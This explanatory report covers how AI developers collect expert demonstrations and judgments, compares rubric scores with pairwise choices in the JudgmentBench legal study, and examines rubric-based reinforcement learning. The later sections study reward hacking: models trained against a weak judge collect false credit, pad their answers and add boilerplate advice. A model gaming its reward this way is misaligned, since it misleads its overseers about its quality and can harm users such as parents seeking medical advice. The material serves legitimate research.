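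The tasks leave out much of what professionals do. Each request contains the full context, which often takes effort to find at work. The tasks also exclude work that depends on tacit knowledge, proprietary software or conversations with other people. A finished spreadsheet doesn't show the order in which the accountant checked the figures.

### Recorded work and simulated workplaces

For a model that operates a computer, a demonstration can be a recording of someone doing the work. Each step pairs what was on the screen with what the person did next, such as opening an invoice or correcting an amount, and the model learns to predict the next action. A recording shows the sequence of work and the checks along the way, which the finished product doesn't, but it usually leaves out the reasons unless the person explains them. Small errors also accumulate, so a model that gets each step right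 98% of the time completes a 50-step task without error only 36% of the time. A recording of flawless work doesn't show the model how to recover from a wrong click.

Simulated workplaces address that problem by letting the model try the task itself. In a copy of an accounting program, it can enter a wrong amount, notice that the accounts don't balance, and correct it. Software can check the final state of the accounts, or a judge can apply a specialist's rubric to the result. The specialist contributes the task, realistic records and the standard for success, and the model works out how to do it. According to Foody, the team at Deeptune, which Mercor bought in 2026, spent two years recreating hundreds of business applications for this purpose. This is a vendor's account of its own product, and it includes no measure of how much models improve after practicing in these copies. The copies also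 leave out what colleagues know, such as why last month's figures were wrong.

Employers can also record people who never agreed to be demonstrators. In April 2026 Meta told its American staff that it would record their mouse movements, clicks, keystrokes and screenshots, according to Token Runner's *Teaching AI to Do Your Job* (2026), which draws on reporting by The Verge. Meta said its models "need real examples of how people actually use" computers. Its chief technology officer told an employee that nobody could opt out on a company laptop, and more than 1,800 people signed a petition. Accounts conflict on whether Meta trained any model on the recordings. If it did, the data would differ from commissioned demonstrations because nobody would have selected the work for its quality, and the recordings would include shortcuts, mistakes and half-finished tasks.

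### Requests for past work

Developers can also ask specialists for work they have already done. Outlook Business' *OpenAI Asks Contractors to Upload Real-World Work to Train Next-Gen AI Agents*, citing Wired, reports that OpenAI and Handshake AI asked contractors to upload real files from past or current jobs, including code and presentations, along with the original requests. The files would reportedly help train and evaluate OpenAI's next models.

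A real request is valuable because a client or manager wrote it without thinking about AI. They may have been vague, assumed knowledge of earlier conversations, or asked for the wrong thing, while invented tasks tend to be tidier. The file shows how a professional dealt with these problems, but not whether the client was satisfied or whether a good presentation came after two rejected attempts.

The contractors also had to remove private and proprietary information, and OpenAI gave them a tool for this called "Superstar Scrubbing". Besides the risk to confidentiality, removing details can damage the example. For example, a consultant might have advised a retailer to close four stores because their leases were about to expire. If the consultant deletes the store names and lease dates, the model gets the recommendation without the reason for it. Training on the file by imitation would then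 teach the model to recommend closures without seeing the evidence for them.

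## Rubric scores and pairwise choices compared on the same legal work

A fair test of rubrics against pairwise choices needs the same experts to use both. For *JudgmentBench*, researchers at Stanford, working with Snorkel AI and Harvey, which sells AI systems to law firms, had one pool of lawyers judge work on the same 30 legal tasks in both ways. The lawyers' pairwise choices matched the intended order of quality far better than their rubric scores did. But a follow-up experiment linked about two thirds of the pairwise choices' advantage over guessing to document length.

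### The tasks and the lawyers

Harvey supplied the tasks from BigLaw Bench, its collection of work typical of large American law firms, along with rubrics written by its own experts. Sixteen tasks concern transactions, such as rewriting an indemnification clause in a client's favor, and fourteen concern litigation, such as drafting questions for prospective jurors. The rubrics have between 2 and 26 criteria, some of them very specific. One rubric in the collection, for picking out the important facts in a witness's testimony, awards points for mentioning particular phrases from the transcript.

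To test the two formats, the researchers needed documents whose order of quality they knew in advance. They had Claude Opus 4.6 write each document at a single level ("excellent", "good" or "intermediate") across six qualities: analytical depth, precision, completeness, clarity of reasoning, judgment and nuance. A partner at a large law firm thought the resulting differences plausible. GPT-5.4 preferred the excellent document to the good one in 69 of 100 pairs and the good one to the intermediate one in 67 of 100, so the levels overlapped considerably.

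The 51 lawyers had a median of ten years' experience. For each task, a lawyer received three documents, one from each level. On one task the lawyer scored all three against the rubric, and on the next chose the better document in each of the three pairs, with no ties allowed. No lawyer did both on the same task, because reading the documents once would have influenced the second round. The scores and choices for each task therefore came from different lawyers in the same pool.

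This produced 1,539 rubric scores and 1,530 choices, and took about 242 hours. The researchers value that time at $242,000, assuming a billing rate of $1,000 an hour. But Snorkel AI typically paid its lawyers $100 to $150 an hour, which would put the cost at about $24,000 to $36,000. The eleven lawyers from law firms took part through their firms' pro bono programs without extra pay.

### Two ways to measure success

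When a lawyer scores documents against a rubric, the win rate is the share of pairs that the scores put in the intended order. Suppose a lawyer uses a 15-point rubric to score three sets of juror questions and gives the excellent set 9 points, the good set 11 and the intermediate set 8. Only the excellent and good sets are in the wrong order, so the win rate is two thirds. When a lawyer chooses directly between documents, the win rate is the share of choices that go to the document meant to be better. Tied rubric scores count as half, and guessing would give a win rate of 0.5.

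The other measure pools the lawyers before it checks the order. For rubrics, the researchers averaged the scores at each level. For choices, they used the Bradley-Terry formula, the one that turns comparisons into scores for a reward model. Either way, each task ends up with a ranking of the three levels, which the researchers compared with the intended ranking. With three items, Spearman's rank correlation is

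$$\rho = 1 - \frac{d_1^2 + d_2^2 + d_3^2}{4}$$

where each $d$ is the number of places by which an item is out of position. If the average scores came out in the order of the example, the excellent and good sets would each be one place off, and the correlation would be 1 - 2/4 = 0.5. A perfect order gives 1, a reversed order gives -1, and random orders average 0.

| | Choices | Rubric scores |
|---|---|---|
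| Average rank correlation | 0.908 | 0.150 |
| Win rate | 0.669 | 0.542 |
| Tasks with good ranked above intermediate | 28 of 30 | 18 of 30 |
| Tasks with excellent ranked above good | 25 of 30 | 16 of 30 |
| Tasks with excellent ranked above intermediate | 29 of 30 | 17 of 30 |
| Median time per judgment | 1.9 minutes | 4.7 minutes |

The difference looks much bigger in the correlations than in the win rates because pooling judgments magnifies small advantages. Each pair of levels on a task received 17 choices on average. If every lawyer is right two thirds of the time and they judge independently, the majority of 17 is right about 92% of the time. At the rubrics' win rate of 54%, the majority would be right only about 64% of the time. Russell Yang, who presented *JudgmentBench* at a Snorkel AI event in June 2026, pointed out that even lawyers who were right 51% of the time would reach a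 correlation of 1 if there were enough of them.

The win rate is the better measure of how reliable a single expert's judgment is, and it was about 13 percentage points higher for pairwise choices than for rubric scores (95% confidence interval 7 to 19). A single lawyer's judgment can be expected to contradict the intended order one time in three with a pairwise choice and almost half the time with a rubric.

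### What the criteria picked up

For each criterion that awards points, the researchers compared the marks of documents from different quality levels. In about 75% of these comparisons, the two documents received the same mark. When an excellent document was compared with an intermediate one, the excellent document earned more in 14.1% of comparisons and less in 10.5%. A criterion that checks for a particular fact can't separate two documents that both contain it, and Claude could include the fact at any level of quality. The lawyers' scores were spread over the whole possible range, so the rubrics were not too easy, but most of that spread had little to do with the quality the researchers had varied.

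The rubrics may have been measuring something else. The researchers took five of them at random, with 84 criteria, and asked Harvey to explain the purpose of each criterion. About 80% of the criteria matched one of the six ways in which quality varied. Most of those concerned completeness, and fewer concerned depth, nuance or the willingness to take a position. A rubric written to cover all six might have done better. When an audience member asked Yang whether the rubrics were just not good enough, he replied that a full answer would require comparing choices with the best possible rubrics. Experts wrote the existing rubrics before anyone planned this test, which is a mild point in their favor, and developers who buy rubrics get the same kind.

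Judge models showed the same pattern as the lawyers, and more strongly. All eight models tested did better when choosing between two documents than when scoring them with a rubric. Claude Opus 4.8 picked the intended document in 89.0% of pairs, but its rubric scores put only 46.5% of pairs in the right order, slightly worse than guessing.

GPT-5.4's marks suggest that deductions are one reason. On average, intermediate, good and excellent documents earned 9.4, 9.9 and 10.3 points for criteria they met, which is the intended order. But they also lost 1.9, 2.3 and 3.0 points for faults, which left totals of about 7.5, 7.6 and 7.3. The judge deducted points for every occurrence of a fault, and longer documents have more room for faults. Without deductions, GPT-5.4's scores ranked the excellent document above the intermediate one in 83% of tasks, up from 37%. The lawyers' scores improved much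 less, from 57% to 63%. This doesn't show that deductions are a mistake, because wrong advice to a client is a fault in a memo of any length.

### The effect of length

Claude wrote longer documents when told to be excellent. The excellent version was typically about twice as long as the intermediate one, and the better document was the longer one in 99.3% of the pairs. Someone with no knowledge of law could have had a win rate of 0.993 by always picking the longer document, compared with the lawyers' 0.669.

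Length plausibly affected the lawyers' choices, because they chose quickly. In half the pairs, one document was at least about 595 words longer than the other. At 240 words a minute, the extra text alone would take about two and a half minutes to read, longer than the median choice took. A lawyer might already have read one or both documents in an earlier pair, but many probably skimmed. A simple statistical model given only features such as word count, sentence length and the number of headings also partly predicted the lawyers' choices, scoring 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect.

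To test the role of length directly, the researchers kept each excellent document and had Claude write a new version of the intermediate one that was longer than the excellent one. For example, if the excellent document had 1,500 words and the intermediate one 750, the new intermediate version would have about 2,250. Twelve of the lawyers then returned to judge 300 pairs again. They had originally preferred the excellent document in 70.3% of these pairs. With the new versions, they preferred it in only 43.7%, slightly favoring the longer document that was meant to be worse.

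The researchers split the original advantage into a part due to length, $L$, and a remainder, $Q$, by assuming that the reversal changes only the sign of $L$:

$$0.5 + Q + L = 0.703 \qquad 0.5 + Q - L = 0.437$$

Subtracting the equations gives $L$ = 0.133, and adding them gives $Q$ = 0.070. Length accounts for 13.3 of the 20.3 points above guessing, or about 66%, with a wide uncertainty range of roughly 44 to 94%. If the documents had been equally long, the lawyers would have preferred the excellent one about 57% of the time.

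That is close to the rubrics' 54.2%. The two figures come from somewhat different sets of pairs, and the lawyers did not score the lengthened documents against rubrics, so some of the rubrics' small advantage may also be due to length. Still, after accounting for length, the gap between the formats could be a few points, or zero, rather than thirteen.

Length can also be a sign of quality, however. A longer memo may cover an exception that a shorter one omits, and a lawyer who prefers it for that reason is judging well. Rewriting an intermediate document to three times its length probably added some useful analysis along with padding, so the new version may have been better. The researchers acknowledge that their calculation can't separate a preference for length from a preference for better analysis. A developer who trains a reward model on such choices risks teaching it to favor length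 itself, as has happened with earlier reward models.

Another difficulty is that the prompting made all six qualities rise and fall together. Real drafts are more mixed. A junior lawyer's memo, for example, may be thorough but timid in its conclusions. When the researchers had Claude write documents with mixed profiles, GPT-5.4 still did better by choosing between documents (58%) than by scoring them (45%), but no lawyer judged those documents. The "right" order also comes only from the instructions to Claude, so a lawyer who chose a document meant to be good over one meant to be excellent may have had a sound reason.

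### Easier judgments or tacit knowledge

The researchers offer two explanations for the advantage of pairwise choices. People may find it easier to compare two things than to score one on its own. Or legal work may have qualities, such as persuasiveness and strategic sense, that experienced lawyers recognize but can't easily list beforehand. A rubric can contain only as much of this tacit knowledge as its writer managed to put into words.

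The first explanation goes back at least to 1927, when the psychologist Louis Thurstone set out a way to measure things that have no natural unit, such as the excellence of handwriting or children's drawings, in *A Law of Comparative Judgment*. He assumed that the excellence a person perceives in a specimen varies from one occasion to the next around a typical value. If two specimens are far apart in excellence, one will almost always win, and if they are close, the winner will vary. The distance between them can therefore be estimated from the proportion of wins. In the simplest version, the distance is 1.41 times $x$, where $x$ is the point on a standard normal curve with that proportion of the area below it. A win rate of 66.9% gives $x$ = 0.44, so the lawyers' choices put two levels of quality about 0.6 units apart on average, where one unit is the typical size of the variation in a single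 judgment.

Thurstone also described why comparing can cancel out errors. Someone in a generous mood overrates both specimens, which would inflate two separate scores but doesn't affect the choice between them. This explains little of the result for legal work, because each lawyer scored all three documents for a task, so a lenient lawyer raised the average for every level by about the same amount. Any benefit from comparing must come from finer effects, such as noticing an omission in one draft because the other draft covers the point.

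Thurstone's method requires judges who are not "split in some curious way with prejudices for or against particular elements" of a specimen. Lawyers would be split in this way if some preferred long memos and others disliked them. The method would still produce a tidy scale from their choices, but no one could tell from the numbers that it measured length.

The argument from tacit knowledge comes mainly from education, where Alastair Pollitt proposed comparisons as an alternative to marking exams in 2004. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order* (Whitehouse and Pollitt, 2012), 23 teachers and examiners compared 564 geography essays in pairs, with software choosing the pairs as the results came in. The ranking had a reliability of 0.97, where 1 would mean perfect consistency, though choosing pairs this way can exaggerate the statistic. The paper also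 summarizes Pollitt's broader argument that adding up many "micro-judgements" favors consistency over validity, or whether the marks measure the right thing. This is close to the lawyers' objection to rubrics.

Researchers now use the method well beyond school exams. For *Comparative judgement as a research tool*, Kinnear, Jones and Davies (2025) gathered 101 datasets from several disciplines. *A Collaboratively-Derived Research Agenda for E-assessment in Undergraduate Mathematics* describes the method as promising for goals that are important but "nebulous", such as understanding a concept.

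The legal results offer little direct support for the tacit-knowledge explanation. If tacit knowledge were the main reason choosing worked better than rubrics, the most experienced lawyers should have gained the most from choosing, but they gained the least. Lawyers with 4 to 7 years of practice identified the intended document 74.3% of the time when choosing between two, and their rubric scores put 55.5% of pairs in the right order. For lawyers with at least 20 years, the figures were 55.7% and 50.6%. The senior group had only seven lawyers, so this pattern may be due to chance, and on another measure the researchers found that the advantage of choosing was more consistent among experienced lawyers. Judge models, which have never practiced law, gained more from choosing than the lawyers did.

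Senior lawyers may also have had good reason to disagree with the test's definition of quality. A partner with 25 years of practice who values a short memo that commits to a conclusion could rate the excellent document lower because it has twice the words. The partner's tacit knowledge would then count as error. An experiment that defines quality by prompting a model can't measure knowledge that the prompt leaves out, so this explanation remains plausible but largely untested.

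### What rubrics still offer

*JudgmentBench* did not train a model on either kind of judgment, so it can't show which makes the better reward. But the many ties between documents matter for training, because rubric-based reinforcement learning also depends on differences between one model's answers to the same request. A weak model's answers differ more in which facts they contain, which may be why rubrics helped the 7-billion-parameter model in *Rubrics as Rewards* so much.

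A rubric also records the reasons for a judgment. If lawyers prefer one merger memo to another, the developer learns only which memo won. A marked rubric might show that the losing memo omitted a warrant's expiry date, an error the developer can fix. A law firm can read the criteria before it buys a system and object to one it thinks is wrong, and a regulator or client could later check what the developer had rewarded. The researchers therefore recommend pairwise choices for ranking systems and rubrics for diagnosis. Yang suggested that a law firm choosing between AI tools should ask its own lawyers which outputs they prefer.

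Whether choices save time also depends on the number of documents. Three documents make three pairs, so in this experiment the lawyers made as many choices as they gave scores. For the sixteen answers per request in *Rubrics as Rewards*, comparing all 120 pairs at 1.9 minutes each would take almost four hours, while scoring each answer once at 4.7 minutes would take about 75 minutes. Choices would be quicker only if the lawyer judged fewer than about 40 of the pairs. But these figures leave out the time needed to write the rubric, which can run to many hours. Writing a rubric is worthwhile when people or judge models will use it many times. Choices are better suited to ranking a few finished products once, as experts did with the deliverables for OpenAI's *GDPval*.

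The two formats can also be combined. A lawyer could read a list of points to check and then choose between two drafts, weighing each point as the case requires. The researchers suggest using rubrics this way and also want to infer the criteria that best explain the choices. Either approach would need to control for length, or the recovered criteria might amount to a preference for longer memos.

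The companies behind *JudgmentBench* have a commercial interest in these questions. Snorkel AI sells specialists' judgments, and Yang told its audience that a core concern for such companies is getting the most signal for the least cost. Harvey sells legal AI and tests it with BigLaw Bench. Neither interest clearly favors the result, since Harvey's own rubrics performed poorly and a vendor paid by the hour would lose money if its clients switched to quicker judgments. The researchers released their data, so others can check whether the lawyers' choices reflect more than a preference for length.

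## What happens when a model is trained on an incomplete rubric

The lawyers in *JudgmentBench* marked documents that Claude had written without any training on their rubrics. Gaps in a rubric matter more when a model is trained on it. If there is an easy way to meet a criterion, or if a fault loses no points, the model tends to drift toward that shortcut or fault over many thousands of answers. Researchers call it reward hacking when the score rises but the answers get no better, or get worse.

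Researchers at Scale AI measured this for rubrics in May 2026, and Shan and Shao use their medical result as a case study of what they call rubric exploitation. The Scale AI team trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open 7-billion-parameter model, on medical requests and separately on science requests. They trained it on each subject once with GPT-4o mini as the judge model and once with GPT-OSS-120B, a stronger open model from OpenAI. GPT-5.4, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 marked the answers against the same criteria to check the training judge. On the untrained model's answers, GPT-4o mini agreed with the majority of the three on 82.9% of medical criteria and 75.8% of science criteria. GPT-OSS-120B agreed on 92.1% of both.

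### Credit for unmet criteria

A judge's error rate before training is a poor guide to its errors during training, because the model learns to write what the judge accepts, including what it accepts by mistake. At each stage, the researchers measured the share of the judge's newly given credits that all three stronger models rejected. In medicine, with GPT-4o mini as the judge, this share rose from 39% early in training to 65% at the end, so most of the late progress was false. With GPT-OSS-120B as the judge, it stayed between 15 and 21%. Models with 14 and 32 billion parameters earned more genuine credit under GPT-4o mini, but their share of false credit also rose by about 25 percentage points.

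Scores on HealthBench, which GPT-4.1 graded against physicians' rubrics, followed the same pattern. Under GPT-4o mini, the model rose from 21.4% to 29.3% by step 200, then fell to 27.7% by step 450, losing about a fifth of its gain. Under GPT-OSS-120B, it reached 31.9% and still scored 31.6% at step 450.

Most of the false credits were of three types. The invented examples below apply each type to the parent who asks about a feverish six-week-old.

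| Judge's error | Criterion | Answer that wrongly gets credit |
|---|---|---|
| Accepts part of a compound criterion | Urges immediate care and gives the baby's age as the reason | "Take her to the hospital now." |
| Treats an implication as a statement | States that fever at this age can signal a serious infection | "It's best to be careful with a baby this young." |
| Accepts something on the same topic | Recommends the emergency department tonight | "Call your pediatrician in the morning." |

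The judge's instructions already told it to give credit only when an answer met every part of a criterion. A developer can avoid the first error by splitting compound criteria, but *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* warns that this can give partial credit to answers that are confidently wrong. The earlier rubric for the man with acidic blood requires about 150 mEq of bicarbonate over four hours. If a developer made the amount and the time separate criteria, an answer that recommended the same amount over ten minutes would earn half the points for a dangerous instruction. *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* therefore recommends using the smallest unit that is still meaningful, which for a dose is the amount and the time together. Combined criteria are harder to judge, so the choice depends partly on how good the judge is.

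Few developers could afford to have three leading models grade every stage of training. The Scale AI team found a warning sign that needs no second judge. They had the model write an answer after seeing a request and its rubric, then compared how probable that answer was with and without the rubric. As the model learns what rubrics tend to ask for, the two probabilities move closer together. When GPT-4o mini was the training judge, the gap stopped closing at about the point where the stronger judges' scores peaked. In the medical runs, stopping there would have lost at most 0.13 points from the best score those judges gave, while stopping at GPT-4o mini's own highest score lost 0.45 to 1.81 points.

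In the same measurements, showing the untrained model the criteria raised its medical answers from 25% to 75% of the points from the stronger judges. Training with GPT-4o mini never raised the score without the criteria above 38%. A criterion such as "States that plasma volume increases more than red cell mass" contains the fact it tests, so copying explains much of the difference. But without the criteria, the model could also have been missing points for topics it could have covered but that the question gave it no reason to include. Training on rubrics may partly teach a model which topics to expect in a rubric.

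### Correct marking of an incomplete list

Better judges reduced the false credit but did not make the trained model's answers better overall. The three leading models compared answers to 500 requests from the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B and from the untrained model. With the rubric, they preferred the trained model on 85.8% of requests. Without it, they preferred the untrained model on 78.4%.

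| Quality | Untrained | Trained |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 4.56 | 5.63 |
| Factual correctness | 4.85 | 4.00 |
| Conciseness | 5.71 | 2.80 |
| Relevance | 5.91 | 4.82 |
| Safety | 5.76 | 5.61 |
| Overall | 4.91 | 3.89 |

The answers grew from about 2,100 characters to 5,800 (roughly 350 words to 950). With the stronger judge, the overall decline in science was only about 0.3 points, but the trained model won just 37.6% of comparisons when the judges had no rubric. The declines were much larger with GPT-4o mini as the judge, at 2.26 points in medicine and 1.65 in science.

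To look for an explanation, the researchers had a language model sort the 12,956 criteria for the 500 requests into those that reward including something and those that require avoiding a fault. The first group held 90.2% of the weight. Most of its criteria asked for particular facts, and others for safety advice or for style and format. Criteria against errors or unwanted content held 8.6%, and the rest fitted neither group. A rubric writer can list the facts that a good answer should contain, but can't list every way an answer could be misleading, bloated or subtly false.

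During training, the model's share of presence-based points rose from 27.6% to 42.5%, while its share of the points for avoiding faults fell from 51.6% to 49.6%. With these weights, the first change raised the average score by about 13.4 points and the second lowered it by less than 0.2. The largest increase, from 25.6% to 60.4%, was on criteria for safety advice, such as telling the user to see a doctor. The judges without a rubric rated the answers slightly less safe than before, so the added advice seems to have been mostly boilerplate.

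Among answers to the same request, those that earned more presence-based points tended to be longer and make more factual claims, including more false ones. The proportion of claims that were false barely changed, so the increase in false claims apparently came from the model making many more claims overall. A parent who reads forty statements about a fever is still worse off if one of them gives the wrong dose of medicine.

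Physicians' rubrics in HealthBench also favor presence-based criteria, though less strongly, giving them 76.1% of the weight and criteria about faults 22.5%. When the trained model answered HealthBench questions, its overall rating without a rubric fell by only 0.24 points, and the judges preferred the untrained model on about 57% of the questions with a clear winner. The researchers consider this milder decline consistent with the better-balanced rubrics. But the model had not been trained on HealthBench's rubrics, and the judges never saw them, so the milder decline must come from the questions. The experiment doesn't show whether training on physicians' rubrics does less harm.

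Specialists can write detailed penalties when asked. One example from Rezaei and colleagues is a chemist's rubric for making a ring-shaped molecule from glyoxal, in which 6 of the 20 criteria subtract points. One criterion subtracts ten points for proposing a molecule that can't exist, and another subtracts five for suggesting a reaction that glyoxal doesn't undergo. Counting absolute values, penalties make up 35 of the rubric's 86 points, or 41%.

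### How much weight the result can bear

The judges without a rubric were not neutral either, because their instructions tended to favor shorter answers. They were asked to rate conciseness and relevance, and to score a long list with several errors below a shorter, fully accurate answer. They also rated factual correctness by counting errors, with five or more earning the lowest mark, so a longer answer would score lower even if it had the same error rate per sentence. They were therefore likely to mark down the long answers that training produced. The finding is still useful because people do dislike padding, but the size of the drop depends on the instructions.

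No physicians or patients judged the trained model's answers. The researchers compared the leading models' marks with those of medical and science experts on other answers, written by older GPT-4 models. Agreement was about 80 on a scale where 100 is perfect, compared with about 75 for GPT-4o mini. This supports using the leading models to decide whether an answer meets a criterion. The comparison doesn't test their overall preferences, and all three models could share a preference that people don't have.

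The training rubrics came from RubricHub, a collection of rubrics that language models generated from reference answers, so the result applies most directly to machine-written rubrics. The researchers trained each setup only once, so some of the differences between runs may be due to chance.

They also did not test their explanation by changing the rubrics. If presence-based criteria cause the padding, giving more weight to faults should reduce it. Later work has tried changing rubrics. *Eat Your Precision* (2026) compares its own method with two simple changes. One adds two criteria to every rubric, requiring that each part of the answer be necessary and that each claim be correct. The other has a language model raise the weights of criteria about faults. *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) instead has a model regroup each rubric's criteria under two to five broader dimensions.

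Other work has focused on the judge. *MetaRubric* (2026) examines whether a judge still gives credit for a criterion after the part of the answer that met it is deleted. *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) introduces a testbed in which researchers plant a known bias in the judge and observe whether the model learns to exploit it. The paper criticizes earlier work for documenting the failures without finding what makes judges vulnerable to them.

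### Earlier gains under the same judge

The Scale AI experiment adds to the doubts about *Rubrics as Rewards*, in which GPT-4o mini both gave the rewards and graded the HealthBench answers. Both experiments started with versions of Qwen2.5-7B, so false credit may well account for some of the gain of up to 31% that *Rubrics as Rewards* reported over training on plain scores.

The gains probably weren't all false, though. When GPT-4.1 graded the model trained on GPT-4o mini's grades in 2026, the model still scored 6 points higher on HealthBench at step 450 than the untrained model. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, the plain-score model also trained on GPT-4o mini's judgments, so both it and the rubric-trained model could have learned to exploit the judge. But the rubric-trained model may have had more opportunity, because its training and the test both rewarded meeting lists of criteria.

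The problem might also be smaller in the best version of *Rubrics as Rewards*, where the judge gave one overall score and could mark down a padded answer even when no criterion mentioned padding. None of the experiments tested this.

A better grader would not solve the problem, however. Training with the stronger judge raised the 2026 model's HealthBench score, as graded by GPT-4.1, by about ten points, but judges without a rubric slightly preferred the untrained model on the same questions. A higher HealthBench score therefore isn't enough to show that patients would be better off.

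### Adding criteria during training

Rezaei and colleagues at Scale AI had proposed a remedy in October 2025 called OnlineRubrics, a method that adds criteria for problems after they appear. In the limewater example, an answer earns full marks for saying that carbon dioxide turns limewater milky, even if it adds a correct but irrelevant remark about acidic conditions. Nobody writing a rubric in advance would think to forbid that remark.

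For each request in a training step, the current model writes eight answers and an earlier version of the model writes eight more. A language model, o3-mini, compares the answers in pairs and looks for differences that the existing rubric doesn't cover, including signs of gaming the criteria. It turns these differences into new weighted criteria, and a second call merges duplicates, leaving about eight. The judge, GPT-4.1 mini, then scores the current model's answers on both the new criteria and the original human-written ones.

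The researchers motivate the method with a bound on how far an incomplete rubric can mislead training. Suppose the true reward is the weighted sum of all the criteria that matter, and the rubric contains only some of them. If $g_U$ is the update that the true reward would produce and $g_R$ is the one that the rubric produces, then

$$\|g_U - g_R\| \le \sqrt{\mathbb{E}\,\|\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta\|^2}\;\cdot\;\|w_I\|_1$$

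The square root measures how strongly the probability of the model's answers responds to changes in its parameters. The last term is the sum of the absolute weights of the missing criteria. Adding a criterion lowers the bound, but only if it belongs on the true list. The formula also assumes that the judge marks everything correctly, so it doesn't cover false credit.

The table shows some of the results for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. In AlpacaEval, a judge model compares answers to general requests with those of a fixed opponent. The adjusted version estimates what the win rate would be if both sides' answers were equally long. The results on GPQA-Diamond, the science test, are for models trained on experts' rubrics.

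| Reward | AlpacaEval win rate | Adjusted for length | GPQA-Diamond |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 30.0% | 28.2% | 34.7% |
| Human-written rubrics | 46.4% | 28.0% | 36.2% |
| The same, plus fixed general criteria | 44.4% | 30.3% | 36.6% |
| The same, plus criteria drawn from single answers | 48.1% | 29.4% | 33.6% |
| OnlineRubrics, compared with the starting model | 54.0% | 31.5% | 37.6% |
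| OnlineRubrics, compared with the previous step | 55.0% | 30.4% | 38.1% |

Training on human-written rubrics raised the ordinary win rate by 16 points but did not raise the adjusted win rate. This fits the later finding that models trained on rubrics win by writing more. OnlineRubrics added about 8 points to the ordinary win rate but only 2.4 to 3.5 to the adjusted one, and a fixed list of general criteria gained 2.3 with much less work. On GPQA-Diamond, the best version beat human-written rubrics by 1.9 points, or about four of the 198 questions.

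Many of the new criteria also reward extra content. For the glyoxal question, one version of the method added 13 criteria. Eight reward additions such as reaction yields, a purification strategy, an economic analysis and advice on scaling up, while one rewards concision. Because o3-mini's instructions allow only positive weights, it can discourage a fault only by rewarding its absence.

One result from the same work seems to conflict with the 2026 finding. Gemini 2.5 Pro compared answers without seeing any rubric, and a win counted only if it chose the same answer in both orders. It still preferred the model trained on human-written rubrics to the starting model on 62.2% of general requests and 51.8% of expert ones. This could be because humans wrote the rubrics, or because the training was shorter, with three passes through the data instead of five. The judges' instructions also differed.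 Gemini was told to consider depth and level of detail, among other qualities, and to ignore length, while the 2026 judges were told to rate conciseness and count errors. So whether training on rubrics makes answers worse depends partly on what the judge is told to value.

### Rubrics aimed at the best answers

Another repair starts from the idea that some of a judge's mistakes matter more than others. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Chasing the Tail*, begin with a known result about training that rewards high scores and penalizes moving away from the starting model. If $\pi_0$ is the starting model, $r$ the reward and $\beta$ the strength of the penalty, the ideal trained model gives each answer $y$ to a request $x$ a probability

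$$\pi_r(y \mid x) \propto \pi_0(y \mid x)\, e^{r(x,y)/\beta}$$

Suppose the starting model's answers have rewards spread evenly between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ is 0.2. Training multiplies the likelihood of an answer with a reward of 1, relative to one with a reward of 0, by about 148. About 40% of the trained model's answers then come from the tenth that the judge scores highest, and with a weaker penalty (a smaller $\beta$), nearly all of them do. If the judge ranks the worst 40% of answers in reverse order, little changes, because the trained model rarely writes them. If it ranks the best 40% in reverse order, the answer it scores highest is really better than only 60% of the starting model's answers, and harder training pushes the model toward that answer.

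The argument assumes that answers of equal quality always get equal rewards. Padding breaks this assumption because it can raise an answer's score without improving the answer, so the theory covers only part of the problem.

To rank the best answers more accurately, GPT-4.1 writes a rubric and then refines it. The method scores a pool of answers from strong models, and GPT-4.1 then revises the rubric to separate the two highest-scoring answers. In one example, a girl has chills, double vision and pain at the inner corner of her eye. Two answers from Gemini 2.5 Pro identified an infected blood clot behind the eyes, and each scored 18 out of 20. GPT-4.1 added three criteria, including one requiring urgent imaging to confirm the diagnosis, and the scores became 25 and 22 out of 27.

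The researchers trained Qwen3-8B-Base on 5,000 medical requests. They measured its HealthBench score and how often GPT-4.1 preferred its answers to those of Qwen3-8B, a stronger version of the same model.

| Reward | HealthBench score | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Reward model trained on GPT-4.1's pairwise choices | 30.4% | 26.8% |
| First rubric, without refinement | 30.0% | 21.7% |
| Refined with one pair from a weaker model | 29.1% | 22.4% |
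| Refined with one pair from a strong model | 31.6% | 26.5% |
| Refined with four pairs from a strong model | 33.5% | 31.4% |
| Refined with four pairs from 16 strong models | 35.1% | 34.4% |

The first two rows give a comparison that *Rubrics as Rewards* lacked. A reward model trained on pairwise choices did as well on HealthBench as an unrefined rubric and won more often against Qwen3-8B. Rubrics were better only after refinement. But GPT-4.1 made the pairwise choices, so the experiment doesn't show how either method would do with human judgments.

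GPT-4.1 also wrote the rubrics and judged the comparisons behind the win rates. The researchers used the same model for both to keep disagreement between two models from affecting the results, but a model trained on GPT-4.1's criteria could be expected to do well when GPT-4.1 is the judge. HealthBench is better evidence because physicians wrote its rubrics, although most of their criteria also reward responses for what they include.

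In longer runs, models trained on the first rubrics, or on rubrics refined with a single pair, peaked early and then got worse. Models trained on the most refined rubrics held their scores much longer but eventually declined too. On pairs of strong answers, the first rubrics matched GPT-4.1's preference 40.3% of the time and the best refined rubrics matched it 49.2% of the time, counting ties as errors.

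Refinement also did little to fix the shortage of penalties. Only 6.6% of the changes to the health rubrics added a penalty or prohibition, and these came more often from comparing weaker answers, whose mistakes are easier to see. In the example of the girl with the infected clot, both criteria that separated the two answers rewarded the one that mentioned more.

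## Whose standards the rubrics contain

Decisions that people make before a specialist writes the first criterion largely determine what a rubric rewards and omits. A developer chooses the field, a vendor decides who counts as an expert in it, and written instructions describe what a criterion should look like. Later, someone has to decide what to do when experts disagree. All of these decisions affect how a profession's standards are represented in a rubric, and practitioners don't make all of them.

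### Which occupations have a standard

Developers don't disclose which professions their training rubrics cover, but public tests give a rough idea of which ones specialists' work has covered. Mercor's *A benchmark map of the US economy* starts from the US Department of Labor's list of 923 occupations and their 18,797 tasks. A language model matched the prompts of 29 tests to these tasks, and a task counts as covered if at least five prompts resemble it. The tests cover 924 tasks, about 5% of the total, across 208 occupations. Six of the 22 job families have no covered tasks.

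| Job family | Occupations with a covered task | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Computing and mathematics | 29 of 36 | 81% |
| Law | 5 of 7 | 71% |
| Business and finance | 33 of 48 | 69% |
| Office and administrative work | 21 of 51 | 41% |
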